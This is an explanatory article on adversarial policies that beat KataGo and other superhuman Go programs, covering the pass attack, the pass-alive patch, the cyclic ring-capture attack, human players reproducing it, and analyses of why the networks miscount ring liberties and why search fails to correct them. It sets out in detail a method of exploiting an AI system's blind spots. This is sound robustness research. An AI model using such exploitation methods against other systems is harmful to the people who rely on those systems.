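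Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules that it had trained on and that they had set it to use. KataGo's features for playing people include one that encourages it to pass when the game is nearly over and another that proposes which stones are dead. The researchers switched these features off. Most of their test games also ran through a command that plays one KataGo program against another and does not support them.

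One of the paper's authors wrote in the LessWrong discussion that KataGo would have lost the published sample games under every area-scoring rule set it had supported. Those rules automatically remove dead stones only inside pass-alive territory, and KataGo's walls in the sample games were not pass-alive. A Go player who had blamed a mismatch between the training and test rules then looked up the definition and withdrew the objection.

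Another participant asked whether the network had seen this danger often enough in training to learn it. A search with a normal number of visits would avoid passing, so each such position in training should have made the policy head less likely to pass. But positions where one side is far ahead and has left doomed stones all over its area may rarely come up in self-play. The participant saw no defect worth fixing, since few people run KataGo with so few visits.

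Under the rules KataGo was playing, the pass attack does expose an error in its network. But it is weak evidence about the program people use, which also runs a tree search. To find out whether KataGo had a weakness that did not depend on passing, Wang and colleagues had to block the pass attack.

### The patch and the weakness it added

The pass-alive patch is a hard-coded rule that Wang and colleagues apply after KataGo's search. It sets the probability of passing to zero unless KataGo has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. Territory is pass-alive when every group bordering it is pass-alive and at most one point inside it touches none of them. An algorithm David Benson published in 1976 finds these areas exactly.

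The patch also forbids KataGo to play inside its own pass-alive territory. Without this second ban, a program that could not pass would have to fill its own liberties until it lost the territory. Games against a patched KataGo therefore run until every point on the board is in one player's pass-alive area.

The pass adversary lost all 1,600 of its games against the patched network, which confirmed that its earlier wins had depended on the passes. The simple scripted programs also lost, except for an occasional win by the mirror program. But the patch relies on hand-written knowledge of Go, and it makes KataGo play on in games that are plainly over, which would annoy a human opponent.

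The patch also caused the seki blunders that one of the adversaries learned to exploit. Wang and colleagues give an example with KataGo as Black. Near the end of a game, a black group and a white group in one corner share two empty points. Whoever plays on one of them lets the opponent play on the other and capture. The rest of the board is settled, so Black should pass. The unpatched network with 128 visits does so and wins by 8.5 points. The patched network, also with 128 visits, has to move, plays on one of the two points, and loses its stones in the corner. White then wins by 25.5 points.

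KataGo's *Various bugfixes for search and training* describes a different problem involving passes, which the developers dealt with in a later release. Search could normally correct the network when it badly misjudged a position. But if the search tried a pass, the opponent's pass in reply could prevent the correction or delay it for a long time. The developers added what they call a "crude hack" against this and switched it on by default for analysis and for the standard interface through which other programs run KataGo.

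### Bait, ring, encirclement and capture

The adversary trained against the patched network wins by capturing stones, so it doesn't depend on either player passing early. It sets up a small bait group that KataGo tends to surround, and KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring. Over many moves, the adversary surrounds the ring from the outside, then fills its last liberties and captures it. The bait stones help with the capture by preventing the ring from making secure eyes in its middle. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that KataGo still estimates that it is winning many moves after it has irreversibly lost.

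The plan ends in a race to capture. Suppose the ring has six liberties and the bait group three, with none in common, and KataGo is to move. KataGo can attack the bait and capture it on its third move, when the ring still has four liberties. Each time KataGo plays elsewhere instead, the adversary fills one of the ring's liberties. KataGo can do this three times and still win the race. After the fourth time, the ring has two liberties, and the adversary will capture it before KataGo can capture the bait.

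In this example the capture comes five moves after KataGo's fatal mistake. Wang and colleagues call this distance moves-to-capture. A larger number means KataGo's search has to look further ahead to see the capture while it can still save the ring.

KataGo can also escape by connecting the ring to another of its groups or by capturing some of the stones around it. An expert on the team studied ten games that the adversary had lost. In all ten, the adversary had completed the ring or was one stone short of it. KataGo broke out in six of them, but its moves were typical of a player tidying up a won game and do not show that it had detected any danger.

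In the other four games, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but it let KataGo save the ring. In some of these cases, the adversary delayed the capture because its search predicted the replies of a KataGo without search, which would not have defended. With A-MCTS-R, the adversary found the right move in those positions. The adversary may also misjudge rings itself, and its general play is weak.

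Without search, the patched 2022 network lost all 1,048 of its games to this adversary. At 4,096 visits per move, the adversary won 95.7% of its games against the patched network and 97.3% against the unpatched one, although it had trained only against patched opponents. The patch therefore had not caused the weakness.

The scores tend to be lopsided because, as Wang and colleagues explain, the adversary either captures a large group or gives up almost everything in a failed attempt. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* gives ten sample games against the patched network at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. It builds rings only on boards of 12-by-12 or larger, and wins only on those boards.

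### One game from start to finish

Kellin Pelrine, an expert (6 dan) player on the team, annotated one game in detail. The patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, well into the superhuman range. The adversary played White with 600 visits. According to FAR AI's *Game analysis*, this version of the adversary came from 498 million steps into training, shortly before the end.

The adversary plays poor, unconventional moves from the start. By move 9, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human would have a large advantage as Black.

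At move 20, the adversary starts to build the bait, a small square-shaped group that would normally be considered dead, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and leaves the centre to KataGo, as is typical of its games. The researchers suspect that this helps later, when the adversary starts to play in the centre. KataGo is so strong there that it can seemingly ignore several moves safely.

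The encirclement starts at move 74, when the adversary begins to use its apparently dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it closes in on KataGo's stones in the top left, which form a closed loop with no link to KataGo's other groups. Wu suggested that programs like KataGo have trouble judging such groups, which are normally very rare.

Up to move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Pelrine's diagram marks one point, labelled A, where a black stone would have done it, and he says that there were other simple ways. They would be trivial for anyone who normally plays at KataGo's level, and he thinks that even somebody who had played for a few months or less might have found one. KataGo played elsewhere. (The commentary at one point gives move 189 to the adversary, but Black makes the odd-numbered moves, and the caption to the diagram treats the move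 as KataGo's.)

After that, nothing could save the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

KataGo's estimates can swing back and forth when the capture is close, as they did in a second game on FAR AI's page. An unpatched KataGo played White with 4,096 visits and lost its ring at move 273. It gave itself a 91% chance of winning at move 248 and less than 1% on its next turn. The estimate was back above 99% at move 254, fell below 1% again at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268, and dropped below 1% for good at move 272, one move before the capture. A ko fight was going on during part of this stretch. In most games, KataGo's estimate instead stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture.

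The adversary plays badly against people. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat its strongest version by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public in a month on the server KGS, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was at a disadvantage in these games because its search used KataGo's network to predict the human players' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, since the adversary also does poorly against KataGo checkpoints other than those it trained to beat.

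### How the ring emerged in training

The adversary learned to use rings only later in training. Wang and colleagues sampled its games at about every tenth of the 545-million-step training run, taking five games each time against each of four patched opponents. Three of these played without search: a very early KataGo checkpoint, the strongest 20-block checkpoint and the 2022 network. The fourth was the 2022 network with 4,096 visits. In every sampled game that the adversary won, it captured something that KataGo had misjudged, and KataGo never lost just by playing too cautiously.

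At first the adversary quickly learned to beat the very early checkpoint but improved only slowly against the others. The expert who read the games found no consistent plan in them. The captures usually came soon after KataGo's last chance to prevent them, which suggests that its early checkpoints, playing without search, had trouble counting liberties in many kinds of position.

By about 220 million steps, the adversary was reliably beating both the 20-block checkpoint and the 2022 network without search. By then, it was luring KataGo into building one very large group with few liberties. Around this group it set up many kos and left many of its own single stones in atari. KataGo's final mistake was often to fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep two parts of the group connected. This left the group with one liberty, and the adversary captured all of it.

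In one game from this stage, KataGo could have given up some stones at the bottom of the board to save its main group. Instead, it played a connecting move of this kind, which put the whole right side of the board in atari. The players then exchanged a few moves on the left, which gave KataGo several more chances to rescue the group. It missed them all, and the adversary took the right side.

Some of the large groups in these games were rings, but most were not. KataGo could usually have saved the group, or the important part of it, right up to the moment of capture, so even a moderate search was enough to find the danger. The adversary still won almost no games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move.

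The new method did worse against the very early checkpoint, even though that was by far its weakest opponent. The adversary had to give up most of the board to set the trap. Once far ahead, the checkpoint tended to spend its moves on defence. It captured stones in atari even when other moves were worth more points, and these captures happened to save its large group. Wang and colleagues compare this to human beginners, who defend a lot because they can't tell when they need to. The checkpoint still lost some of these games, so it probably understood the trap no better than the stronger networks did.

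From about 270 million steps on, the adversary mostly captured rings. It did very well against the 20-block checkpoint and the 2022 network without search, but it continued to struggle against search for more than 200 million further steps. Wang and colleagues think its captures still took too few moves. Successful attacks on the 4,096-visit opponent seemed to need a moves-to-capture of at least 3, and many of the adversary's rings fell short of that, often because of the kos and stones in atari it had kept from its earlier method.

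As training approached 500 million steps, the adversary began to build rings whose capture was more moves away, and to beat opponents that searched. The version at 498 million steps had trained against opponents with at most 256 visits per move, but it won 398 of 548 games (72.6%) against the patched 2022 network with 2,048 visits. In the last 47 million steps, the training opponents' search rose from 256 to 131,072 visits per move.

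## The attack in human hands and against other programs

The cyclic adversary had trained only against KataGo, so the flaw it exploited might have been specific to that program. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a zero-shot test, playing the adversary against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training.

Both programs ran their final networks. ELF OpenGo searched with 80,000 visits per move and Leela Zero with up to 40,000. The researchers switched off resignation so that every game ran to the end. To check the programs' strength, they also played both against the 2022 KataGo network at 128 visits, the level at which they estimate KataGo becomes superhuman. Each program won most of those games.

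The adversary won 8 of its 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). With so few wins, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and 1% to 8% for ELF OpenGo.

These results are poor next to 97%, but a novice-level player should not win any games against such programs. In the LessWrong discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a February 2023 post about the attack, Tony Wang, one of the paper's lead authors, wrote that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3245, enough for the world's top 250. The adversary had that success against programs stronger than any human, yet it loses to Wang, who calls himself a weak amateur. It won its games against both programs by capturing rings.

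The adversary's search also predicted every opponent's replies with KataGo's network, so Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo kept making moves it had not expected. Suppose a trap works only if the opponent ignores its ring four times in a row. If KataGo has a 90% chance of ignoring it each time, the trap succeeds in 66% of games. If Leela Zero has a 50% chance, the trap succeeds in 6%, but the adversary still chooses it because its search assumes KataGo's replies. Modelling the other programs properly would have taken a lot of software engineering, and Wang was not sure it would have helped.

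KataGo's creator, David Wu, ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of the AlphaZero method, on test positions and checked their policy and value outputs. All three misjudged cyclic groups as badly as KataGo did. Programs differ in style, so some may build rings less often, but Wu thought the win rates were low mostly because the adversary had not been trained against these programs. He expected that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would beat it consistently.

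### Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, the 6-dan player who had annotated the adversary's games, studied its game records until he could play the attack himself. Playing without computer help on the KGS server, he then won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program then available there. The sample is small, but it puts his true win rate at 68% or more, at 95% confidence.

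Pelrine then played handicap games, in which the weaker player begins with extra stones on the board. He gave JBXKata005 three stones, then five, then nine, and won every time. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional who received nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

In the nine-stone game, the program's stones already surrounded the area where Pelrine wanted to put his bait, which made the first step slightly harder. By move 141 he had enclosed the ring, but his line had many weak points. The program could easily have made two eyes inside the line or captured some of its key stones. It did neither, and by move 227 it had lost the group and resigned.

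Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero with each program using 100,000 visits per move. This KataGo was weaker than the ten-million-visit version the adversary had beaten, but it used nearly 800 times the 128 visits at which play becomes superhuman. These games show that a person can beat such programs, but not how often.

In the KataGo game, Pelrine had his bait in place by move 36. By move 95 he had made completing the ring KataGo's best move. A program can therefore enter the trap by playing well, and its error is failing to defend afterwards. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, unable to save any of its stones in that part of the board.

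Against Leela Zero he took a bigger risk, passing up a safe connecting move to surround the ring. He had enclosed it by move 156, but Leela Zero could still have saved it by capturing one of the groups around it. Leela Zero missed the chance and resigned at move 199.

Pelrine's method follows the same stages as the adversary's, but he must also secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. He told reporters that the attack was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. But he is a strong player. The LessWrong post compares his 6-dan rank to an international master's in chess and warns most readers that they probably could not carry out the attack themselves.

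### Other players, other programs

The Financial Times broke the story in February 2023. The American Go Association shared the article's opening lines, which describe Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking. Other outlets also covered the story. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* repeated Pelrine's remark that the program did not notice the danger even when he had almost finished surrounding its stones.

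By then other players were trying the attack. A user of the Chinese video site Bilibili reproduced it by hand against several versions of KataGo, giving each a nine-stone handicap. The same user showed cyclic positions that KataGo and two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, all misjudged. Wang warned at the time that a program can misjudge a prepared position that nobody could bring about in a real game. Wang and colleagues list independent human wins with the cyclic attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, so the attack does work against FineArt in real games. *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a post on the site MetaFilter, reported that Nick Sibicky, a popular Go teacher on YouTube, beat one of the strongest programs with the attack on video in April 2023.

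These human wins are better evidence of a shared weakness than the zero-shot tests, because a person adapts to the opponent, while the adversary continues to predict KataGo's replies. The wins also required less access. Pelrine did not need a program's weights, its move probabilities or a large number of its games, so an attacker could learn the method on an open-source program and use it against a closed one. All of these programs, however, had convolutional networks and a search like KataGo's, so the wins do not show how much of the weakness came from the network's design and how much from its training. FAR AI later found that a Go program with a transformer network was vulnerable too.

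Strong programs had shared weaknesses before. Wang mentions ladders, which are simple diagonal chases that early networks misread, and a complicated corner sequence called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. Developers fixed both with targeted countermeasures. As far as his team knew, the cyclic attack was the first that could consistently beat top programs using substantial search without replaying a particular sequence of moves.

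### The adversary against people

People who learned the attack could beat KataGo, but the adversary itself was weak enough to lose to Go novices. FAR AI's *Human games* identifies the novice who beat the strongest cyclic adversary as Wang himself. He also beat the pass adversary by a much larger margin.

The cyclic adversary's public copy earned a rank of about 17 kyu on KGS, which fits this result. Later adversaries were also weak against people. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR AI, said in 2024 that his team had beaten those "fairly easily" as well.

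### Is KataGo superhuman?

Wang and colleagues titled their paper *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The author of the LessWrong post drew the opposite conclusion from the same games, stating in the title that there are probably no superhuman Go programs. An earlier version called Go "unsolved", but the author changed the wording after commenters objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody had done for Go.

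The post emphasizes that a strong amateur could now win almost every game, using a method that other strong players could learn. A single human win would not have been enough, since Lee Sedol won one of his five games against DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016, and the author accepts that everyone rightly took that match as the end of human dominance. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI, compared the two scores in his commentary *David beats Go-liath*: AlphaGo had beaten one of the best players in the world 4–1, and a man who was not even a professional had now beaten a top program 14–1.

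One commenter thought this gave humans too much credit, because they were carrying out a strategy that a program had found using between 7% and 14% of the computation that went into training KataGo. The author replied that if a grandmaster prepares for Magnus Carlsen with a computer, finds a refutation of one of his openings and wins with it, she has still beaten him. The same would be true if she had learned the move from a friend or from a book Carlsen had not read, because players win by knowing things their opponents don't, wherever that knowledge came from.

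The commenter added that if someone could query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times and train a program against it, it would be doubtful whether a person using the results had beaten him. The author replied that nobody can memorise a whole tree of winning lines, so the computer has to produce something short and general enough for a person to apply in positions that neither has seen before, and that when a human coach produces this, we call it a tactic or an insight. I know of no better argument on this side of the dispute. Pelrine's games support it, since he had to adapt the method to different opponents and handicaps.

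The other side accepts all of these results and disputes what they measure. Wu told Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* in 2024 that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Gleave said that his team had started to write "typically superhuman". The two quantities are

$$\text{average} = \sum_j w_j\,p_j, \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_j\, p_j$$

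where $p_j$ is the program's chance of beating opponent $j$ and $w_j$ is the share of its games that it plays against that opponent. If one opponent in a thousand uses the cyclic attack and always wins, and the program beats everyone else, its average is 99.9% and its worst case is zero. Before November 2022, hardly anyone KataGo met was using the attack, so its ratings, which reflect the average, could not reveal the problem.

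KataGo is still far stronger than people on average. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played it three times with a two-stone handicap in his favour, losing the first game and winning the next two. Shin had five hours for the deciding game and KataGo had 20 seconds a move, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He began that game 18.5 points ahead, avoided fights, and won by 11.5 points. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reported that his win in the second game, though he had a handicap, was the first by any professional in an official game against KataGo. Pelrine, an amateur, had given a KataGo program a nine-stone handicap and won. The two matches were years apart and under different conditions, but the contrast shows that a program's results against ordinary good play predict little about its results against the cyclic attack.

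Worst-case play is harder to measure in humans, because a professional keeps learning and cannot play a million games against a program in training. According to the LessWrong post, Carlsen probably has no flaw that a generally weak player could exploit, and any flaw a computer found would probably be usable only by another elite grandmaster. That is plausible, but no experiment has tested it.

A participant in another LessWrong discussion, *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, pointed out a difference that does not depend on such a test. Human experts remember a new trick that beats them, or hear about it from others, so it soon stops working, whereas a program with fixed weights keeps losing to it. This supports the sceptics if "superhuman" describes a particular network, such as the one Pelrine beat, but less so if it describes the KataGo project, whose developers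 can train a new network after each defeat.

How much doubt this casts on the label depends on how many such tricks there are. The post described two possibilities. KataGo might have nearly the right concepts, with one or two errors that further training could remove, or there might always be another exploit to find, however many its developers fixed. One commenter was optimistic because researchers had used AI to detect a weakness and so made it possible to remove it. The post described the second possibility as very worrying, and the games played by early 2023 could not rule it out.

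## What the network gets wrong about cyclic groups

KataGo is over 99% confident of winning for most of a typical game that it loses to the cyclic adversary. Wang and colleagues measured the error in these predictions with the cross-entropy loss, $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability that KataGo gave to the actual result. A prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.69. If KataGo is 99% sure of winning a game that it goes on to lose, the loss is 4.6.

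The researchers averaged this loss over games between the adversary and the 2022 network with 4,096 visits and, for comparison, over games the network played against itself. In the games the adversary won, KataGo's loss stayed above the self-play level for most of the game and came close to it only about 40 to 50 moves from the end. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

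A high loss does not by itself prove that KataGo misread the board. In the game that Pelrine annotated, KataGo could still have saved its ring and won easily until move 189. So an estimate of 99% at move 100 was a fair judgment of the position, though a bad forecast of how KataGo would play it. Once the ring could not be saved, a high estimate was wrong. To find out whether the ring itself causes the error, the researchers needed pairs of positions that were nearly identical except for the ring.

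### The same position with and without a ring

Wang and colleagues took positions containing a closed ring and changed a stone or two to break it, without changing anything that matters for the result. They also made a control pair in which the ring was already broken and the change did not affect it. KataGo's network evaluated every position without search.

| Source of the position | Change between the two versions | Real status of the ring |
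|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, with few moves left to play | a pair of adjacent stones swaps colour | doomed |
| A researcher's game against KataGo | one stone changes colour | doomed |
| Adapted from a game between the adversary and KataGo | one stone moves by one point | alive |
| Control, from the same game as the row above | the latest stone moves | already broken |

In the hand-built pair, the score, the best next moves, every group's liberties and every group's chances of survival are the same in both versions. In the pair from the researcher's game, the score differs by at most one point, which does not change who is winning. A good player would judge the two versions alike in each pair, but many KataGo checkpoints evaluated them very differently.

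David Wu had made similar edits. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, where he posts as polytope, he described breaking rings with a crosscut, a two-by-two square of stones whose colours alternate. Neither colour connects diagonally through the square, so the ring is open, but the stones inside still cannot get out. The network's error went away, even though the surrounding group still had another group trapped inside it. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were mostly on the outside or shared with the stones inside.

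Wu offered these edits in reply to a participant who doubted that the ring alone could explain the error, since KataGo solves other life-and-death problems in which a group's liberties are on the inside. Wu answered that this supports his view, because KataGo copes with interior liberties when there is no large ring and consistently fails when there is one. The edits show that closing the ring is enough to cause the error in these positions, but not that the network judges every other large group correctly. Partway through its training, the adversary was beating a version of KataGo that played without search by capturing very large groups, most of which were not rings.

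An incomplete ring may also cause the error. In the game Pelrine annotated, KataGo misjudged a ring with one stone missing, and Wang and colleagues think the network probably treats such a group as closed. In the hand-built pair and the pair from the researcher's game, changing a stone's colour puts an opposing stone in the gap, so the ring's owner can no longer fill it, which may be why the error disappears.

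### Liberties counted more than once

Wu had noticed the weakness before anyone exploited it. Writing as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on the forum Life in 19x19, he said he had tested other Go programs on cyclic groups a couple of years earlier. He said the new part was a program that played for such positions automatically. Wang and colleagues did not know of the weakness until their adversary found it.

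Wu's explanation starts with the network's 3-by-3 convolution windows, which move information across the board only one point per layer. Training also adjusts each layer separately, so the network has no single counting procedure it can repeat until the count is finished.

A simple way to count a group's liberties under these limits is to pass running totals along its stones in both directions. If a stone receives a total of 3 from the east and has a liberty of its own to the north, it passes 4 on to the west. The totals are correct for a tree-shaped group, which may branch but never loops back on itself, because every route ends. In a ring, the totals keep going round and add the same liberties again.

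The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from measurements of KataGo. Take a ring of 16 stones that has four liberties, each touching only one of the stones. Number the stones in order around the ring, and let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties that touch stone $i$. The total that reaches stone $i$ from one side after $t$ layers is

$$r_i^{(t)} = \ell_{i+1} + r_{i+1}^{(t-1)}, \qquad r_i^{(0)} = 0$$

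The corresponding total from the other side is $s_i$, and the network's estimate for the group is $\ell_i + r_i + s_i$. Suppose first that the ring is missing one stone, which had no liberties of its own. The other 15 stones form a line, so nothing arrives from beyond either end. After 14 layers every stone has the correct total of four, and further layers don't change it.

| Layers | Estimate with one stone missing | Estimate with the ring closed |
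|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 8 or 9 |
| 32 | 4 | 16 or 17 |
| 64 | 4 | 32 or 33 |

After 16 layers on the closed ring, the total from each side has gone all the way round and includes all four liberties. Every further 16 layers add another four per side. The higher figure applies to stones that touch a liberty. A group with four liberties in a race to capture needs attention soon, whereas a group with 16 can usually wait many moves. KataGo plays as if the group had something like the larger number.

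The two main papers describe Wu's hypothesis differently. Wang and colleagues describe a counting error in which information goes around the ring and the network does not detect when it returns to a point already covered, so each liberty is counted several times. Tseng and colleagues describe a local test of whether a group is alive, which convolutional networks learn and which fails on larger groups. These descriptions are compatible, since a test built from neighbour-to-neighbour totals is local. But Wu's own comments attribute the failure to the loop. He says the test works for a large group shaped like a tree. He says it also works for a tiny ring, such as the stones around a one-point eye, because a few layers can take in the whole shape.

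Another comment in the LessWrong discussion explains why training might settle on the faulty procedure. The correct concept is the set of empty points next to a group, with each point counted once. The faulty one is a sum over neighbouring stones that never turns straight back the way it came. Making the sum correct on loops requires a record of every point already visited, which takes more memory. Programmers make the same mistake when their code for exploring a graph doesn't record where it has been, so it works on trees but fails on cycles.

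Ordinary games do little to teach the network the better procedure. Wu estimated that large rings not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, and said that when one decides a professional game, it usually makes the news in the Go world. Even when such rings occur, a network that overrates them will often be right by luck, because a false eye on a ring can work as a real one. The opponent can normally destroy a false eye by threatening some of the stones around it, which forces the owner to fill the eye to stay connected. On a ring, those stones may already be connected the long way round. Go players call a group that lives this way a two-headed dragon.

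KataGo's developers later started a small share of the training games, well under 1%, from positions that already contained rings. Wu reported that within two months the network's predictions had shifted dramatically in many of these positions. He took this as support for the idea that they had been too rare in training. He was more than 70% confident in the explanation as a whole, and said that even if the details were wrong, the combination of convolutions and scarce data was probably the main reason.

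The argument about convolutions is now weaker, because Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a transformer, which is not limited to passing information between neighbours, and it also loses to ring attacks. Wu had said beforehand that he did not know how such a test would turn out. The result does not weaken the argument from scarce data, or the argument that the faulty procedure is simpler, if it is also simpler for a transformer.

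### Liberties or eyes

Wu included marks in KataGo's inputs for groups with one, two or three liberties. An ordinary program computes these marks, so the network does not have to count every liberty itself. If the network's only mistake were to count too many liberties, its estimate should fall as soon as the ring was down to three. But in many games, the estimate stays high until one move before the capture.

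The marks do help with a related problem. Wang and colleagues report that Go programs occasionally fail to see that they or their opponents can capture a very large group on the next move, in positions that an intermediate human would judge correctly, and that the marks reduce such errors in KataGo. Leela Zero gets no such marks, and Wu points to known positions in which it could not tell that a large group was in atari. He concludes that these networks learn many overlapping rules of thumb rather than a general method of counting, and that nothing forces the rules to be right in rare cases.

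In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 study of Leela Zero, Wu suggested looking at eyes before liberties. His experiments with several networks indicated that they make the same mistake with eyes. If the network adds up partial eyes along the stones, a ring with one partial eye can be counted as having two or more. Overcounting eyes would do more damage than overcounting liberties, because a group with two eyes is alive whatever surrounds it, while the survival of a group with many liberties depends on the groups around it. The training games are almost perfectly consistent in showing that two eyes mean life.

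This would fit how late the reversal comes. A group with two one-point eyes and no other liberties is completely safe, so a mark for two liberties is consistent with a belief that the ring has two eyes. The mark for one liberty contradicts that belief, but it appears only one move before the capture. The timing is weak evidence, however, because KataGo was also searching in these games, and even a short search finds a capture that is one move away.

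Wu also expects the network to represent liberties differently from how the rules define them. Strong players count fighting liberties, meaning the number of moves the opponent would actually need to capture a group. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of which is an eye, and the opponent cannot safely play on the other without first making a connecting move. Capturing the group then takes three moves, so it has three fighting liberties. The number can depend on which opposing group it is racing against, and a ko can make it fractional. A researcher looking for a channel that counts literal liberties might therefore not find one, even if Wu is right about the loop.

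### Signals inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error in the network's activations, the numbers in each layer's 256 channels for every point of the board. They compared nine checkpoints at roughly equal intervals of training: the 2022 network, four earlier ones and four later ones. Only the last two had trained on cyclic positions, and those two already handled some of these positions better.

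The team compared each checkpoint's activations on the ring position from the researcher's game with those of the 2022 network, measuring the differences relative to the largest activation in each layer. The checkpoints were much alike up to about layer 11 of some 40. The last checkpoint then gradually diverged from the rest, clearly from about layer 16 and most strongly from layers 21 and 22. When the researchers averaged over whole channels instead of looking at single points, the two checkpoints with cyclic training separated from the others after layer 21. The other checkpoints, which had ordinary training for similar lengths of time, showed no such change.

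The team then plotted individual channels. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board between the 2022 network and the last checkpoint. Two of these, labeled M4 and K15 in the plots, also stood out when the researchers kept the network fixed and compared the ring position with its broken version. Layer 25 showed no comparable difference.

The same channels stood out in the hand-built pair, with the signs reversed because the other player was to move. They differed less in the pair where the ring was alive, and showed nothing unusual in the control pair, where the ring was already broken. The researchers conclude that these channels respond to the ring rather than to any small change on the board. They also note that the checkpoints begin to diverge before layer 26, so the error may start earlier and be most visible in these channels.

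These results are correlations from three pairs of positions and one control. Nobody changed the channels to see whether KataGo's judgment changed with them. The channels may instead carry the network's overall estimate of who is winning. That estimate differs greatly within each of the two pairs with a doomed ring, so a channel that carried it would differ too, even if it had nothing to do with rings. Such a channel would not differ within the control pair, whose positions the network rates alike, and would probably differ less within the pair where the ring is safe.

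The difference also covers the whole board, which supports the same conclusion. A running total of liberties should appear on the ring's own stones, whereas the layers that average over the whole board add the same amount to a channel at every point. The study of Leela Zero found that this network stores information about a position's value in checkerboard patterns across the board. M4 and K15 could be similar summaries, in which case the miscounting happens earlier in the network. Wang and colleagues did not look for totals that grow from layer to layer around a ring, which would be the most direct sign of Wu's mechanism.

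Activation patching would be a stronger test. A researcher runs the network on two positions, copies some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. The matched pairs suit this test because their positions are nearly identical but the network treats them differently. If copying channels M4 and K15 from the broken ring into the closed one corrected the estimate, those channels would be part of the computation that produces the error. Repeating this layer by layer could show where the error begins.

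The study of Leela Zero used methods of this kind on ladders, the diagonal chases that early networks misread. It traced the network's judgment of whether a ladder works to a small set of components, including one channel that appears almost as early in the network as it could. The study used Leela Zero because KataGo receives ladders and liberty counts as inputs, which would have made the question less interesting. It left the cyclic attack as an open question. According to the LessWrong discussion, a separate group tried a problem related to liberty counting and made little progress. Haoxing Du, who had worked on Leela Zero's internals, still thought that a rough explanation of the cyclic attack would probably not be very hard to find.

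No such explanation seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, when comparable work on board games concentrated on chess. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) used activation patching and switched off parts of a network to study how chess programs represent future positions. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) also switched off parts of a chess network. It describes related work by Litman that linked a single component of another chess network to suppressing aimless knight moves.

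## Why tree search inherits the network's error

KataGo normally searches ahead before each move, which could correct its network's error about a ring. It usually does not, and the original cyclic adversary won most of its games even when KataGo used ten million visits per move. The search has no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. The network that misjudges the ring also evaluates every unfinished position in the search, and its policy head largely determines which moves the search examines.

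### Averaging removes noise and leaves bias

MCTS rates a move by averaging the network's estimates for the positions beneath it. Errors that differ from position to position tend to cancel in such an average. Suppose the estimate for position $i$ is

$$\hat v_i = v + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $v$ is the true value, $b$ is a bias, meaning an error common to all the positions beneath the move, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise, a separate random error that is zero on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ estimates has an expected squared error of

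$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More visits reduce the noise in the search's average but not the bias in the network's estimates. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, a 99% chance of winning is 0.98. If KataGo gives that rating to a position it has already lost, the bias is 1.98. If the noise is 0.3 per estimate, averaging over a hundred visits reduces it to 0.03, and ten thousand visits reduce it to 0.003. The bias remains 1.98, so the average still rates the lost position as a near-certain win.

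The ring causes a bias because it is present in every position that the search reaches after the careless move. A line ten moves deep contains the same ring with ten more stones on the board, and whatever makes the network overrate the ring in one of these positions does so in nearly all of them. KataGo's averaging over rotated and mirrored boards doesn't help either, because these changes leave the ring intact.

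*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) mathematically separates the same two errors, along with a third that arises when a program has to learn how its world behaves. KataGo avoids the third because it has the exact rules. In the paper's analysis, bias in the network's estimates matters less the deeper the search goes, because later rewards count for less. KataGo averages its estimates without this discount, so a wrong estimate from twenty moves ahead counts as much as one from the next move.

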